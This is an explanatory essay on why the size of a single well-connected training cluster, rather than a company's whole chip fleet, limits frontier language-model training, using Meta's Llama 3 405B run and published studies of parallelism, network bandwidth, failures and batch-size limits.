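# Why the largest training cluster, not total datacenter capacity, limits frontier model training

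## What a training run is and why a fleet is not one machine

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a text to predict what comes next. A training run is the continuous process that produces one model's weights. AI companies train models on specialised chips, mostly NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The largest companies have these chips at many sites, where a site is a datacenter campus with one or more buildings. A company's fleet is all the chips it can use, at every site and for every purpose, including answering users' questions, running experiments and training new models. A single training run can use only the part of the fleet whose network connections let the chips work on that run together. This part is the training cluster, and its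 size has limited the largest runs more than the size of the fleet has.

### From a batch of text to new weights

Software first splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training then proceeds in steps, each of which processes one batch of tokens, usually millions in a large run. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on many chips, divides a step on a single GPU into three parts. In the forward pass, the model predicts each token in the batch from the tokens before it. The backward pass uses the errors in those predictions to compute the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the errors. The third part applies those changes, and the next step begins with the updated weights and a new batch.

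The unit for counting this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, puts the forward pass at about two FLOP per parameter per token and the backward pass at about twice that. A whole run therefore takes roughly six FLOP per active parameter per training token. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, this rule gives 3.8e25 FLOP (38 followed by 24 zeros). A more careful count gives 4.06e25, so the rule is accurate enough for most purposes.

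A large run takes on the order of a million steps, which must happen in sequence because each step needs the weights that the previous one produced. Two datacenters therefore can't each run half of the steps at the same time. Extra chips help only if they share the work inside each step, and they must exchange results before the step can end.

### Sharing one step among thousands of chips

Data parallelism is the conceptually simplest way to split a training step among groups of chips, according to *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends in AI. Each group holds a full copy of the model and processes a different share of the batch. The groups then exchange and average their gradients in an operation called an all-reduce, and every copy makes the same update. Apart from rounding differences, the result is the same as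 if one enormous machine had processed the whole batch.

A frontier model is too big for one chip, so developers must also split each copy. Tensor parallelism divides the calculations within a layer among several chips. Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different chips and passes intermediate results between them. Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many specialised sub-networks but use only a few for each token. It puts different sub-networks on different chips.

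Large runs combine several of these methods, which put very different loads on the network. Tensor parallelism needs the most bandwidth and data parallelism the least, according to the tutorial *Part 5: Language Modeling with 3D Parallelism*. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism among the chips with the fastest connections. If a run has to span multiple buildings or campuses, data parallelism is the natural method to use over the long links between them.

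Most large runs have been synchronous, meaning every chip must finish a step before any chip starts the next. One slow chip, a "straggler", therefore delays all the others. Even in a test with only 32 GPUs and a small mixture-of-experts model, *FlashMoE* (2025) found that the 95th-percentile data exchange took 1.32 times as long as the average, and GPUs that were ready early had to wait for the exchange to end.

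One way to avoid waiting for slow workers is asynchronous training, in which the system updates the weights as soon as any worker delivers a gradient. But by the time a late gradient arrives, the weights it was computed for have changed, and *Straggler Tolerant and Resilient DL Training on Homogeneous GPUs* (2025) notes that such stale gradients can slow the gain in accuracy. The paper proposes a compromise in which each update uses gradients from some of the workers without waiting for the rest. Developers could train asynchronously, but they have mostly chosen synchronous training because the model otherwise learns somewhat less from the same amount of compute.

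Whether chips at the two ends of a link can keep up with each other depends on the link's latency, which is how long a signal takes to cross it, and its bandwidth, which is how much data it carries per second. Latency is the smaller problem over ordinary distances because a signal in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so 1,000 km adds 5 milliseconds to a step that lasts seconds. Bandwidth is a bigger problem because the gradient contains one number for every weight. Epoch AI calculated that a good business internet connection, with a bandwidth of 10 gigabits per second and a latency of 100 milliseconds, could transmit the gradients of a model with at most 560 million parameters in one second. At that bandwidth, one exchange for a 405-billion-parameter model would take about eleven minutes, and the exchanges in a run of a million steps would take about twenty years.

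Two datacenters can thus have a good internet connection that is still too slow for training one model across both. Engineers call a system "communication bound" when exchanging data takes longer than computing. From that point, as *How to Scale Your Model* explains, adding chips no longer brings a proportional gain in speed. Dedicated fibre with far more bandwidth can greatly reduce the time spent exchanging data, so the limit on a run depends on the links a company has built between its sites as well as on what it has built inside them.

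### Ten sites, ten models

The compute that goes into a run is a product of four numbers:

training compute = chips in the run × peak FLOP per second of each chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak that goes into training the model. It never gets near 100%, partly because chips wait for data from memory and partly because some calculations can't start until others finish. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models. They put the peak of NVIDIA's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, at close to 1e15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format. They also say that a state-of-the-art run lasts two to four months.

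Take a company with ten sites of 100,000 such chips each. (xAI's site in Memphis was the first to reach that number of H100s, in July 2024.) At 40% utilisation, a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, on one site comes to

100,000 × 1e15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5e26 FLOP.

That is enough, by the rule of six, to train a model with a trillion active parameters on about 58 trillion tokens. The fleet performs ten times as much arithmetic in those 100 days, 3.5e27 FLOP. But if the sites can't exchange gradients fast enough, the company can only train separate models at each site, with 3.5e26 FLOP each. It can train ten models on different data, keep only the best one, or use nine of the sites for something else. Training a single model with 3.5e27 FLOP in that time requires all million chips to work on the same steps.

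Could the company train ten models separately and combine them at the end? Erben and colleagues considered almost exactly this case, because they had to advise regulators on how to count it: ten models of 1e25 FLOP each, joined into one mixture-of-experts model. They recommended counting the compute of the largest component and not the sum, on the reasoning that such a combination mostly draws on abilities the parts already have. They also judged that merging models yields diminishing returns for the compute invested. This is advice about accounting, and they would revisit it if evidence appeared that developers were getting round thresholds this way. Still, it's a fair statement of why ten medium models are a poor substitute for a large one. (Methods that merge the copies repeatedly during training are a different matter, and a more promising one.)

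Training compute is an imperfect measure of how good a model is. The same study warns that compute in the main training phase has become less closely linked to capability as developers have added other techniques, such as letting models reason at length before answering. A tenfold difference in compute is still large, and companies spend billions of dollars to get it.

### Why a longer run is a poor substitute

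A company could also try to increase training time, another term in the formula. One site could reach 3.5e27 FLOP by itself if it ran for 1,000 days. No frontier developer has done anything like this, and *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) gives the main explanation.

A developer with a fixed budget who wants the best model by some deadline has to decide when to buy chips and start training. Starting earlier gives more training time, but starting later gives better chips for the same money. If the compute that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate *g* per year, the total compute for a run of length *L* that ends on the deadline is proportional to *L* times e^(−*gL*), which is greatest when *L* = 1/*g*. Any longer run yields less total compute than one that starts later and finishes on the same day.

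With *g* at 0.281, the estimate for hardware progress alone, the best length is about 3.6 years, so the 1,000-day run would be reasonable. The best length is much shorter when other kinds of progress are included, especially better training methods, since a developer mostly fixes the method when the run begins. Hardware and software progress together reduce it to 1.2 years. Growing budgets reduce it further, to 6.5 months, or to 10.2 months if the developer can add new chips during the run.

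Epoch AI later redid the calculation with newer figures, using a threefold gain per year from algorithms and a 1.35-fold gain from hardware. It estimated the best run length at 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the same cluster, a run of 8.6 months provides about 2.6 times as much compute as a run of 100 days, and a run of 14.2 months provides a little over 4 times as much.

Software progress alone, at threefold a year, gives a best run length of about eleven months, even for a company that already owns its chips. Suppose the company trains for 1,000 days, while a rival with an identical site waits 900 days and then trains for 100. The rival's methods would by then be about 15 times as efficient, more than enough to offset a run one tenth as long. At the low end of Epoch AI's range for the pace of progress, a doubling each year, they would be only about 5.5 times as efficient,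 and the 1,000-day run would be better unless the rival also had newer chips.

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* compared the model with the lengths of past runs. All the proposed limits except the shortest held up, but the data did not support the model's account of how researchers choose a run's length, and two of its assumptions looked false. In a comment on the post, someone from Epoch AI defended the calculation as an upper bound but granted that developers also weigh other factors. That seems about right, since the calculation is a weak guide to the length of any particular run but a decent reason to doubt that anyone will soon spend three years on one.

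Runs have been getting longer by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's figures, and at that rate they would reach the limit around 2027. After that, a developer who wants to keep scaling at the old pace has to use more chips in each run, either by building larger clusters faster or by spreading the run over several clusters. Renting chips doesn't remove this need and, if anything, gives a developer a reason to wait even longer before starting and then train briefly on even more chips at once.

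### The claim, and the trouble with the word "cluster"

Epoch AI says the "conventional wisdom" that "large pretraining runs require large contiguous compute buildouts" is wrong. (Pretraining is the main phase, in which the model learns from a huge body of text.) A fuller version of that view, which circulated in 2024, held that training, as developers then did it, had to happen within a single cluster, so the size of that cluster limited how good a model a company could train in a few months. On this view, everything else, including serving users and experimenting with smaller models, could run on many separate clusters of a handful to a few thousand chips, wherever power was available. Its proponents added that this might soon change, possibly in 2025 or 2026, because spreading a run over several campuses would keep the power demand at each one manageable.

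Analysts rely on the claim when they rank companies by their largest installation. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, has compared xAI with Meta and Anthropic by datacenter capacity "for a single training cluster". Epoch AI tracks the record for the largest single site, which has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and links it to the training of more capable models. The distinction between fleet and run also matters in forecasts. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that a slowdown in construction would first slow the growth of a company's total stock of compute. Training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if the company gives them a larger share of that stock. This assumes that the run can reach the extra chips.

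How much of this is true depends on what counts as a cluster. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, had to decide the question in order to compile a dataset of some 500 systems, and they weighed four definitions:

- the chips in a single building;
- the chips on a single campus;
- the chips within a fixed distance, such as two or five miles;
- any set of chips capable of training a large model together, at whatever distance.

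They chose the campus largely for practical reasons. A building is too narrow, since fast networks often join several buildings on one campus. A fixed distance requires exact locations, which they mostly did not have. The functional definition is closest to what one wants to know, but it requires network details that companies almost never publish. Even the campus definition was hard to apply, and for 20 entries they could not tell whether the system occupied one campus or several. They also acknowledged that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had trained large models on chips at more than one campus, which their dataset does not capture.

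If "cluster" means a building, the claim is out of date, since Meta and others have trained models across several buildings. If it means a campus, the claim has known exceptions, and whether it holds depends on how common and how efficient they are. If it means any chips that can share one run, the claim is true almost by definition. Under that definition, the ten sites in the example could be one cluster or ten, depending on the fibre between them. The open question is then how much of its fleet a company can connect, and at what cost.

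Engineers have not settled on a term for training runs that span several clusters. The technical note *Multicluster training* uses its title as the term, and compares such a run to one tightly coupled job running on three national supercomputers at once. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls it "scale-across".

The boundary of a cluster can also change. Pilz and colleagues counted systems whose networks were too weak for efficient training, because an owner can usually upgrade the network for 10% to 20% of the system's total cost. Their figures, like most public ones, therefore describe the hardware on a campus. Such a figure is an upper limit on the size of a training run only if the campus isn't linked to another one well enough to train across both.

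## Llama 3 405B: a synchronous run in one building

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which its papers mostly call Llama 3, in 2024 and published an unusually full account of the training. The technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes the network layout and how the work was divided, and lists what broke during 54 days of training. *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie et al., 2025) later added measurements from the same run. Much larger runs have followed, but this one is still a good example of tightly coupled training.

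The cluster had about 24,000 H100 GPUs, and the run used up to 16,384 of them. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) confirms that all were in one building. Meta trained the smaller Llama 3 models on another cluster, which had a different type of network. One would expect this if a second cluster can't easily join a run, although Meta doesn't give this as its reason.

The bandwidth between two GPUs depended on whether they were in the same server. The eight GPUs in a server exchanged data over NVLink, a short-range connection that NVIDIA rates at 900 gigabytes per second per GPU, or 450 in each direction. For traffic outside the server, each GPU had a network port of 400 gigabits per second, which is 50 gigabytes per second, or a ninth of NVLink's rate in each direction.

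Two servers shared a rack, and 192 racks made up a pod of 3,072 GPUs. Within a pod, the switches could carry all the traffic the GPUs could produce. Between pods the oversubscription ratio was 1:7, so if every GPU sent data to another pod at once, each would get about a seventh of its normal bandwidth. Meta evidently found this limiting, since its next network had a ratio of 1:2.8, according to *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025).

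### One step through the machine

For most of the run, each step processed 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 16.8 million tokens. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, that takes 4.1e19 FLOP. Each of the 16,384 GPUs achieved about 4e14 FLOP per second, or 41% of its peak, so a step took about six seconds. Meta started with smaller batches, and the whole run took roughly 1.1 million steps.

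One copy of the model's weights takes up 810 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, ten times the memory of an H100. Meta therefore divided each copy among 128 GPUs in 16 servers. Each server formed one stage of a pipeline, and its eight GPUs split the work of that stage by tensor parallelism. Meta ran 128 copies in parallel, which required 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 GPUs. Each copy received 16 of the 2,048 sequences in each batch and passed them through its pipeline as 16 micro-batches.

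**Within a server**, each chip stored an eighth of every weight matrix and computed part of each layer's output. The chips had to exchange these parts to form the complete output before any of them could continue. Chu and colleagues count four such exchanges in every layer. The backward pass needs about as many as the forward pass, so each chip took part in roughly a thousand exchanges per step. Each exchange involved 8,192 × 16,384 numbers, or 268 megabytes at two bytes per number. Any delay in this traffic makes the step longer. Meta's engineers point out in @Scale's *Scheduling and Sharding Considerations for Network Efficiency* (2024) that it is hard to overlap with computation, because the chips have nothing to compute until it arrives.

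**Between servers**, data moved along the pipeline. Each server held about eight of the model's 126 layers, spaced so that a micro-batch went through all 16 servers about eight times in the forward pass and eight times in the backward pass. When a server finished a layer, each of its chips sent an eighth of the output, 34 megabytes, to the corresponding chip in the next server. In the backward pass, the chips sent gradients of the same size. Each transfer involved only two chips and took less than a millisecond over the 400-gigabit network. When a transfer was late, the receiving server could work on another micro-batch if one had already arrived. Otherwise it sat idle.

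**Between copies**, the chips exchanged gradients once per step. Corresponding chips in the 128 copies held the same 1/128 of the model. They summed their gradients so that each chip ended up with the total for a small share of those weights. Each chip then updated its share and sent the new weights to the other 127. Together, the two exchanges are equivalent to an all-reduce. This traffic ran over the same 400-gigabit ports and was the best able to tolerate the weak links between pods.

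The chips could transfer most of the gradients and weights while they computed. The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first, so the chips can send the last layers' gradients while they compute the rest. They can likewise receive a late layer's new weights while the next forward pass is still in the early layers. In Llama 3, only the first transfer of weights and the last transfer of gradients held up the computation, according to Chu and colleagues. A short delay therefore slowed training little, but a delay longer than the computation it overlapped would stop all 16,384 chips, since none could continue without the new weights.

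The amount of data each chip sent in a step can be calculated from these figures and the formulas in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021). That paper showed how to combine the three methods on thousands of GPUs. The times below assume that the links run at full speed.

| Kind of parallelism | Data sent per chip per step | Time over NVLink | Time over the 400-gigabit port |
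|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | about 240 GB | 0.5 s | 4.7 s |
| Pipeline | about 9 GB | 0.02 s | 0.2 s |
| Data | about 19 GB | 0.04 s | 0.4 s |

Tensor parallelism stays inside the server because each step would have taken more than ten seconds instead of six if its traffic had used the ordinary network. Data parallelism got the longest links because it communicates only once per step and mostly in the background, even though it moved about twice as much data as pipeline parallelism in this run. Meta's engineers describe a rule for placing very large jobs that follows the same order: tensor traffic stays within a rack, pipeline traffic stays within a zone of the building, and only data-parallel traffic may cross between buildings.

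### The size of the gradient

Meta did most of the run's arithmetic in a 16-bit format but added up the gradients in 32 bits, because rounding errors accumulate over so many additions. With one number for each weight, a full gradient therefore came to

405 billion × 4 bytes = 1.62 terabytes.

The updated weights travelled in 16 bits, which adds 0.81 terabytes.

The 128 chips holding each copy of the model split the gradients between them, so each had to send about 12.7 gigabytes through its own port on the cluster's network. That takes a quarter of a second at 50 gigabytes per second. Even at a seventh of that speed, it would take 1.8 seconds, which is still less than the roughly four seconds the backward pass lasts.

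Over a 10 Gbps line, sending one gradient would take about 22 minutes, twice the earlier figure for a model this size, which assumed 16-bit gradients. Sending the weights would take another 11 minutes. Two sites sharing the run over such a line would compute for six seconds, then wait about half an hour. They could halve the wait if each site added up half of the gradient and updated the matching half of the weights, but they would still wait 16 minutes for every six seconds of work.

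If each site first added up the gradients from its own copies of the model, the line between sites would have to carry only one gradient in each direction. Sending 1.62 terabytes during a four-second backward pass requires about 3.2 terabits per second, and sending the weights during the two-second forward pass requires about the same. That is 320 times the bandwidth of the 10 Gbps line, but only as much as eight of the cluster's 16,384 network ports. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that nearly all of the exchange overlaps with computation and the line always runs at full speed. Still, it suggests that exchanging gradients would not by itself have forced Meta to train Llama 3 in one building, provided that Meta had a very good link to another one.

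### The pipeline bubble

Even with a perfect network, the servers in a pipeline can't all be busy all the time. At the start of a step, the second server has to wait until the first has finished a micro-batch, the third has to wait for the second, and so on. At the end, the servers run out of work one at a time. Engineers call this idle time the pipeline bubble.

Narayanan and colleagues derive its size as follows. Suppose that the pipeline has *p* stages, that a batch consists of *m* micro-batches, and that each stage needs one unit of time to take a micro-batch forward and backward. A stage then works for *m* units and idles for *p* − 1, so

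idle time ÷ working time = (*p* − 1) / *m*.

With 16 stages and 16 micro-batches, this is 15/16, and the chips would be idle for almost as long as they worked. Meta avoided most of this by giving each server several separate pieces of the model instead of one block of consecutive layers. A server can then pass on its first result after one layer, which shortens the wait. With *v* pieces per server, the ratio falls to

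(*p* − 1) / (*v* × *m*).

Llama 3 had eight pieces per server, so the formula gives 15/128, or about 12%, and Chu and colleagues measured 12%. Using eight pieces instead of one also requires eight times as many transfers between servers.

The number of micro-batches matters just as much. Meta also trained with 8,192 GPUs on the same batch of 16.8 million tokens. Each of the 64 copies then had 32 micro-batches, and the measured bubble was 5%. Doubling the number of chips halved the work of each copy and lengthened the bubble. Speed per chip fell from 430 to 400 teraFLOP per second, so training was about 1.86 times as fast with twice as many chips. With another doubling and the same batch, the formula gives a bubble of 23%. Larger batches would help only up to a point, which is one limit on how many chips can share a run.

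Chu and colleagues considered replacing the pipeline by having each chip fetch the weights it lacked over the network, layer by layer, but the network would have been the bottleneck. With 16,384 GPUs and this batch size, each group of eight chips would have had only one sequence to process per step. Each byte of weights fetched would have supported about 8,000 FLOP in the forward pass, while an H100 at full speed can do almost 20,000 in the time its port delivers a byte.

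The pipeline affected the model's design. Besides running their layers, the first server had to turn tokens into lists of numbers and the last had to compute the predictions, so dividing the layers equally left these two with too much to store or compute. Meta removed one layer from each, so the model has 126 layers instead of 128. In a test on a smaller version, this raised training speed by 6.5%.

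### A breakdown every three hours

In the 54 days the technical report covers, the run stopped 466 times. Of these stops, 47 were planned, for example to update firmware or change the dataset. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours.

| Cause of unexpected interruption | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs, including their memory | 268 | 64% |
| Software bugs | 54 | 13% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
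| Unplanned maintenance of servers | 32 | 8% |
| Everything else | 30 | 7% |

Meta attributes 58.7% of the interruptions to GPU problems, but its own counts give 64%, because one row mistakenly lists the 148 interruptions caused by faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the 419 total instead of 35.3%. Silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong numbers without reporting an error, caused six of the interruptions.

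Any one chip could stop the run, though individual chips were not especially unreliable. If 16,384 were in use throughout, there was about one unexpected interruption for every six years of chip operation. When a chip fails, the other seven in its server can't complete their layers, so the 15 other servers that hold that copy of the model soon run out of work. The other 127 copies can finish their own calculations, but the sum of the gradients lacks the failed copy's contribution. Meta's software restarted the whole job from the last checkpoint, a saved state of training, and the chips repeated any steps completed since then. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop every half hour.

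Meta nevertheless kept goodput, the share of time spent on useful training steps, above 90%. The run lost at most 130 of its 1,296 hours, or about 17 minutes per interruption, and only three interruptions required much manual work. Frequent failures therefore don't by themselves make a synchronous run of this size impractical, but they do reduce the cluster's output. At 41% utilisation and 90% goodput, the cluster averaged about 37% of its theoretical peak over the calendar time of the run.

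### Waiting for the slowest chip

A slow chip can be harder to deal with than a failed one because the run continues. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the delay spreads. The slow chip delays its tensor-parallel group, which delays the pipeline, which then delivers its gradients late to every other copy of the model.

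A slow chip is also hard to find, because almost every chip in the cluster appears to be waiting for data. Meta's engineers looked first for the slowest copy of the model, then for the slowest pipeline stage in that copy, and finally for the slowest chip in that stage. Within a single server, the chip that spends the least time on communication is probably the slow one, because the others reach each exchange earlier and wait for it. Even then, that chip may be slow only because a chip outside the server is delaying it.

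A chip can be slow without being defective. In the last part of the run, Meta trained the model on sequences of 131,072 tokens and divided each sequence among 16 groups of chips. The model could relate tokens only to others in the same document, so a chip that received a long document had more to compute. In a job on about 8,000 GPUs, Chu and colleagues found that the slowest chip spent 1.44 times as long computing as the fastest. Communication between the parts of a sequence held up the chips for 7.6% of the total time, and about two thirds of that was waiting for the slowest chip in each group, which a faster network would not have reduced.

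Lin and colleagues found much the same at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. They used records of 3,079 training jobs from early 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs, to simulate how long each would have taken if equivalent operations had all run at the same speed. Stragglers had slowed 42.5% of the jobs by at least 10%. Common causes were an uneven division of layers among pipeline stages, sequences of different lengths, and pauses while the software cleared unused memory. Faulty machines were not a significant cause. Larger jobs were not slowed more than smaller ones, which is evidence against the idea that stragglers necessarily get worse as clusters grow, though only 3.6% of the jobs used 5,000 GPUs or more.

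Some disturbances affected Meta's whole building. Training speed varied by 1% to 2% over the day because midday heat made the chips adjust their clock speeds. When tens of thousands of GPUs paused together to save a checkpoint or wait for a data exchange to finish, the building's power demand could change instantly by tens of megawatts, enough to strain the electricity grid.

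## How many chips can share one run: the limits calculated by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph

Meta got 1.86 times the speed from twice the chips. At some point, adding chips to the same building stops being worth the cost, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) tried to calculate that point in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*. They estimated the largest run a developer could finish in three months before moving data, within and between chips, seriously lowered utilisation or made the run impossible. An experiment would have needed millions of GPUs, so they wrote a simulator that searches for the best way to divide a run among chips. It assumes an unlimited supply of chips that never fail.

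The limits exist only because the run has a deadline. Assuming a deadline is fair, since Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile.

### The latency wall

Since steps must happen in sequence, a run takes at least as long as the number of steps times the shortest possible step.

The number of training steps is the number of training tokens divided by the batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 gives the best model for a fixed amount of compute. Training a model with *N* parameters on batches of *B* tokens then takes 20*N*/*B* steps.

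The shortest possible step depends on the number of layers, because data must pass through them in order, first forward and then backward. The simplified model in the paper has two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction, so a step includes at least four per layer, one after another. On an A100, the NVIDIA chip that preceded the H100, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, however small the matrices. They use 9 microseconds to allow for the network as well. With 100 layers, this gives

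shortest step = 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds.

Llama 3's steps took about 1,700 times as long, so these delays hardly matter at present, but they limit the size of future runs. Three months of 3.6-millisecond steps comes to about 2.2 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per batch, roughly the batch size of GPT-3, those steps can process 8.6e15 tokens, enough for a model with 430 trillion parameters. By the rule of six, that run takes about 2e31 FLOP, more than 500,000 times as much as Llama 3 405B. Buying more chips can't raise this limit, which Epoch AI calls the latency wall.

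The estimate is rough because small errors in the inputs cause larger errors in the result. Doubling the batch size lets the run process twice as many tokens, and so train a model twice as large, which quadruples the maximum compute. Doubling the number of layers cuts the maximum compute to a quarter. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the result accurate to within one or two orders of magnitude.

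### Where utilisation starts to fall

A run becomes inefficient long before it reaches the latency wall. Multiplying two square matrices with sides of length *d* takes about 2*d*³ FLOP but moves only about 3*d*² numbers to and from memory. Halving *d* therefore cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data movement only to a quarter. As more chips share a step, each multiplies smaller matrices and spends more of its time moving data.

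An H100 working with 8-bit numbers can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time its memory delivers one byte, so it needs matrices of roughly 900 by 900 to avoid waiting for data. The links between servers are much slower than memory, so a server of eight H100s needs a piece of a matrix measuring about 26,000 by 26,000. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the largest weight matrices in Llama 3 405B measure 16,384 by 53,248, which is only a little larger than one such piece. This helps explain why Meta used tensor parallelism, which splits each matrix across chips, only within a server.

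Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say a run stops scaling well when utilisation drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. In their simulations of three-month runs on H100s, this happens at 2e28 FLOP for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and at 7e28 FLOP for mixture-of-experts models. The limits are higher on the older A100, at 3e28 and 2e29 FLOP, because NVIDIA increased the H100's arithmetic speed more than the speed of its memory and links.

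A run of 2e28 FLOP in three months needs about 6.4 million H100s at 40% utilisation, 64 times as many as xAI had in Memphis in July 2024. Even if all million chips in the ten-site example were in one place, a run on them would be well below the threshold. Companies were therefore limited by how many chips they could put on a well-connected site, which was still far fewer than such a site could use.

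Past the threshold, more chips still speed up the run, but each contributes less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that utilisation falls with roughly the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so eight times the chips would give four to five times the speed. At the latency wall, adding chips no longer speeds up the run.

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a shorter account of the same work, put the threshold about three years away, based on a largest known run of 5e25 FLOP and compute growing four to five times a year. Reaching the threshold requires a 400-fold increase, which at that pace would take closer to four years. Money may run out first, since a run of 1e30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

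The model is optimistic in leaving out chip failures and some memory traffic, and in assuming that work is spread evenly among experts. Its assumption about batch size matters more and may well be too pessimistic.

### Critical batch size

A larger batch relaxes both limits, up to a point, because it gives each chip more work between exchanges and reduces the number of steps. The gradient from a batch is an estimate based on a sample. When the batch is small, the estimate is noisy, and doubling the batch lets the model learn about as much in half the steps. Once the batch is large enough for the estimate to be accurate, most of the extra tokens add little new information.

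McCandlish and colleagues described this trade-off in 2018 with a formula that researchers still use. To reach a given loss, which measures a model's prediction error, a run with batch size *B* needs

tokens = *D*min × (1 + *B*/*B*crit)

steps = *S*min × (1 + *B*crit/*B*).

*D*min is the smallest number of tokens that can reach that loss, and *S*min is the smallest number of steps. The critical batch size, *B*crit, is *D*min divided by *S*min. A run at the critical batch size needs twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of steps. With a batch ten times larger, it needs 11 times the minimum number of tokens and 1.1 times the minimum number of steps. The larger batch therefore uses 5.5 times as much compute as the critical batch size and reduces the number of steps by 45%.

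In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) measured how the critical batch size changes with scale. They trained small language models, mostly with 100 million to 3 billion parameters, using different batch sizes and amounts of data. For each batch size, they fitted a curve of loss against tokens and used it to find how many tokens were needed to reach the same loss. The critical batch size grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens and did not depend on model size. Zhang and colleagues had found nearly the same exponent in 2024 with a different training method, which makes the result more convincing. Training on a hundred times more data therefore allows a batch about ten times as large, but still takes about ten times as many steps.

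Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed slower growth, and their threshold depends heavily on this assumption. The table shows where utilisation would fall on H100s under three assumptions, with 20 tokens per parameter. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published the formula in the last row in 2024.

| Assumption about batch size | Growth in the batch with 100 times the tokens | Utilisation falls at |
|---|---|---|
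| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline | 4.6 times | 2e28 FLOP |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8.7 times | 3e30 FLOP |
| DeepSeek | 20 times | 3e33 FLOP |

The latency wall also moves, which is why the last figure can exceed 2e31. Bergsma and colleagues' result is close to the middle row, and so is a related result from Schaipp (2026). *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* finds that the batch size giving the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data grows as the number of tokens to the power of 0.57, again regardless of model size. For Llama 3's roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, Schaipp's formula gives a batch of about 20 million tokens, close to the 16.8 million that Meta used. The baseline threshold of 2e28 is therefore probably too low, perhaps by a factor of a hundred, although all these formulas are extrapolated from much smaller runs.

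The training method may matter too. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reported a small test of a different way of updating the weights. The loss was almost the same for batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens, even though the model was trained on only 10.4 billion tokens in total.

The effect of training smaller models on more data, as developers often do, is less clear. Llama 3 405B, for example, was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect this approach to make parallel training harder, since a smaller model has narrower layers to split and more data means more steps. But more data also raises the critical batch size, as Bergsma and colleagues point out. In their calculations, small models trained on a lot of data were among the best choices for a developer who wanted to finish training quickly. They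 assumed, however, that extra chips would mainly process more data at once. If developers could also spread a larger model over more chips without losing time, large models with less data would train faster.

### Ten times the chips for Llama 3

In Meta's run, each of the 128 copies of the model had 16 sequences per batch to keep its 16 servers busy. If Meta had used ten times as many GPUs with the same batch, there would have been 1,280 copies with an average of only 1.6 sequences each. Some copies would have had two sequences and the others one, and those with one would have had to wait for those with two.

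With only two sequences to process, at most two of the 16 servers have anything to do at any moment. The simple formula for the pipeline bubble doesn't apply here, because it requires at least as many micro-batches as pipeline stages. With fewer, the servers also wait each time the micro-batches start another pass through the pipeline, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give a corrected formula. The table applies it to Meta's set-up, ignoring all other delays and taking a step on 16,384 GPUs to last six seconds.

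| GPUs | Sequences per copy | Length of a step | Average share of time not lost to the bubble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 32 | 11.4 s | 94% |
| 16,384 | 16 | 6.0 s | 90% |
| 32,768 | 8 | 5.7 s | 47% |
| 163,840 | 1 or 2 | 5.4 s | 10% |

Using ten times as many chips would shorten each step by only a tenth. Even doubling the number of chips would leave them idle more than half the time, whereas the simple formula gives a bubble of just 23%. A newer pipeline schedule can remove the bubble, but with 16 stages it needs at least 31 micro-batches.

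Meta could have split each sequence among ten groups of chips, much as it did with its longest sequences. This would have filled the pipelines again and, at best, reduced the step to 0.6 seconds. But exchanging gradients and weights would still have taken 0.4 seconds per step at the full speed of each chip's network port, and 2.7 seconds at a seventh of that speed, the worst case between Meta's pods. The network, rather than the pipeline, would then have limited the speed of the run.

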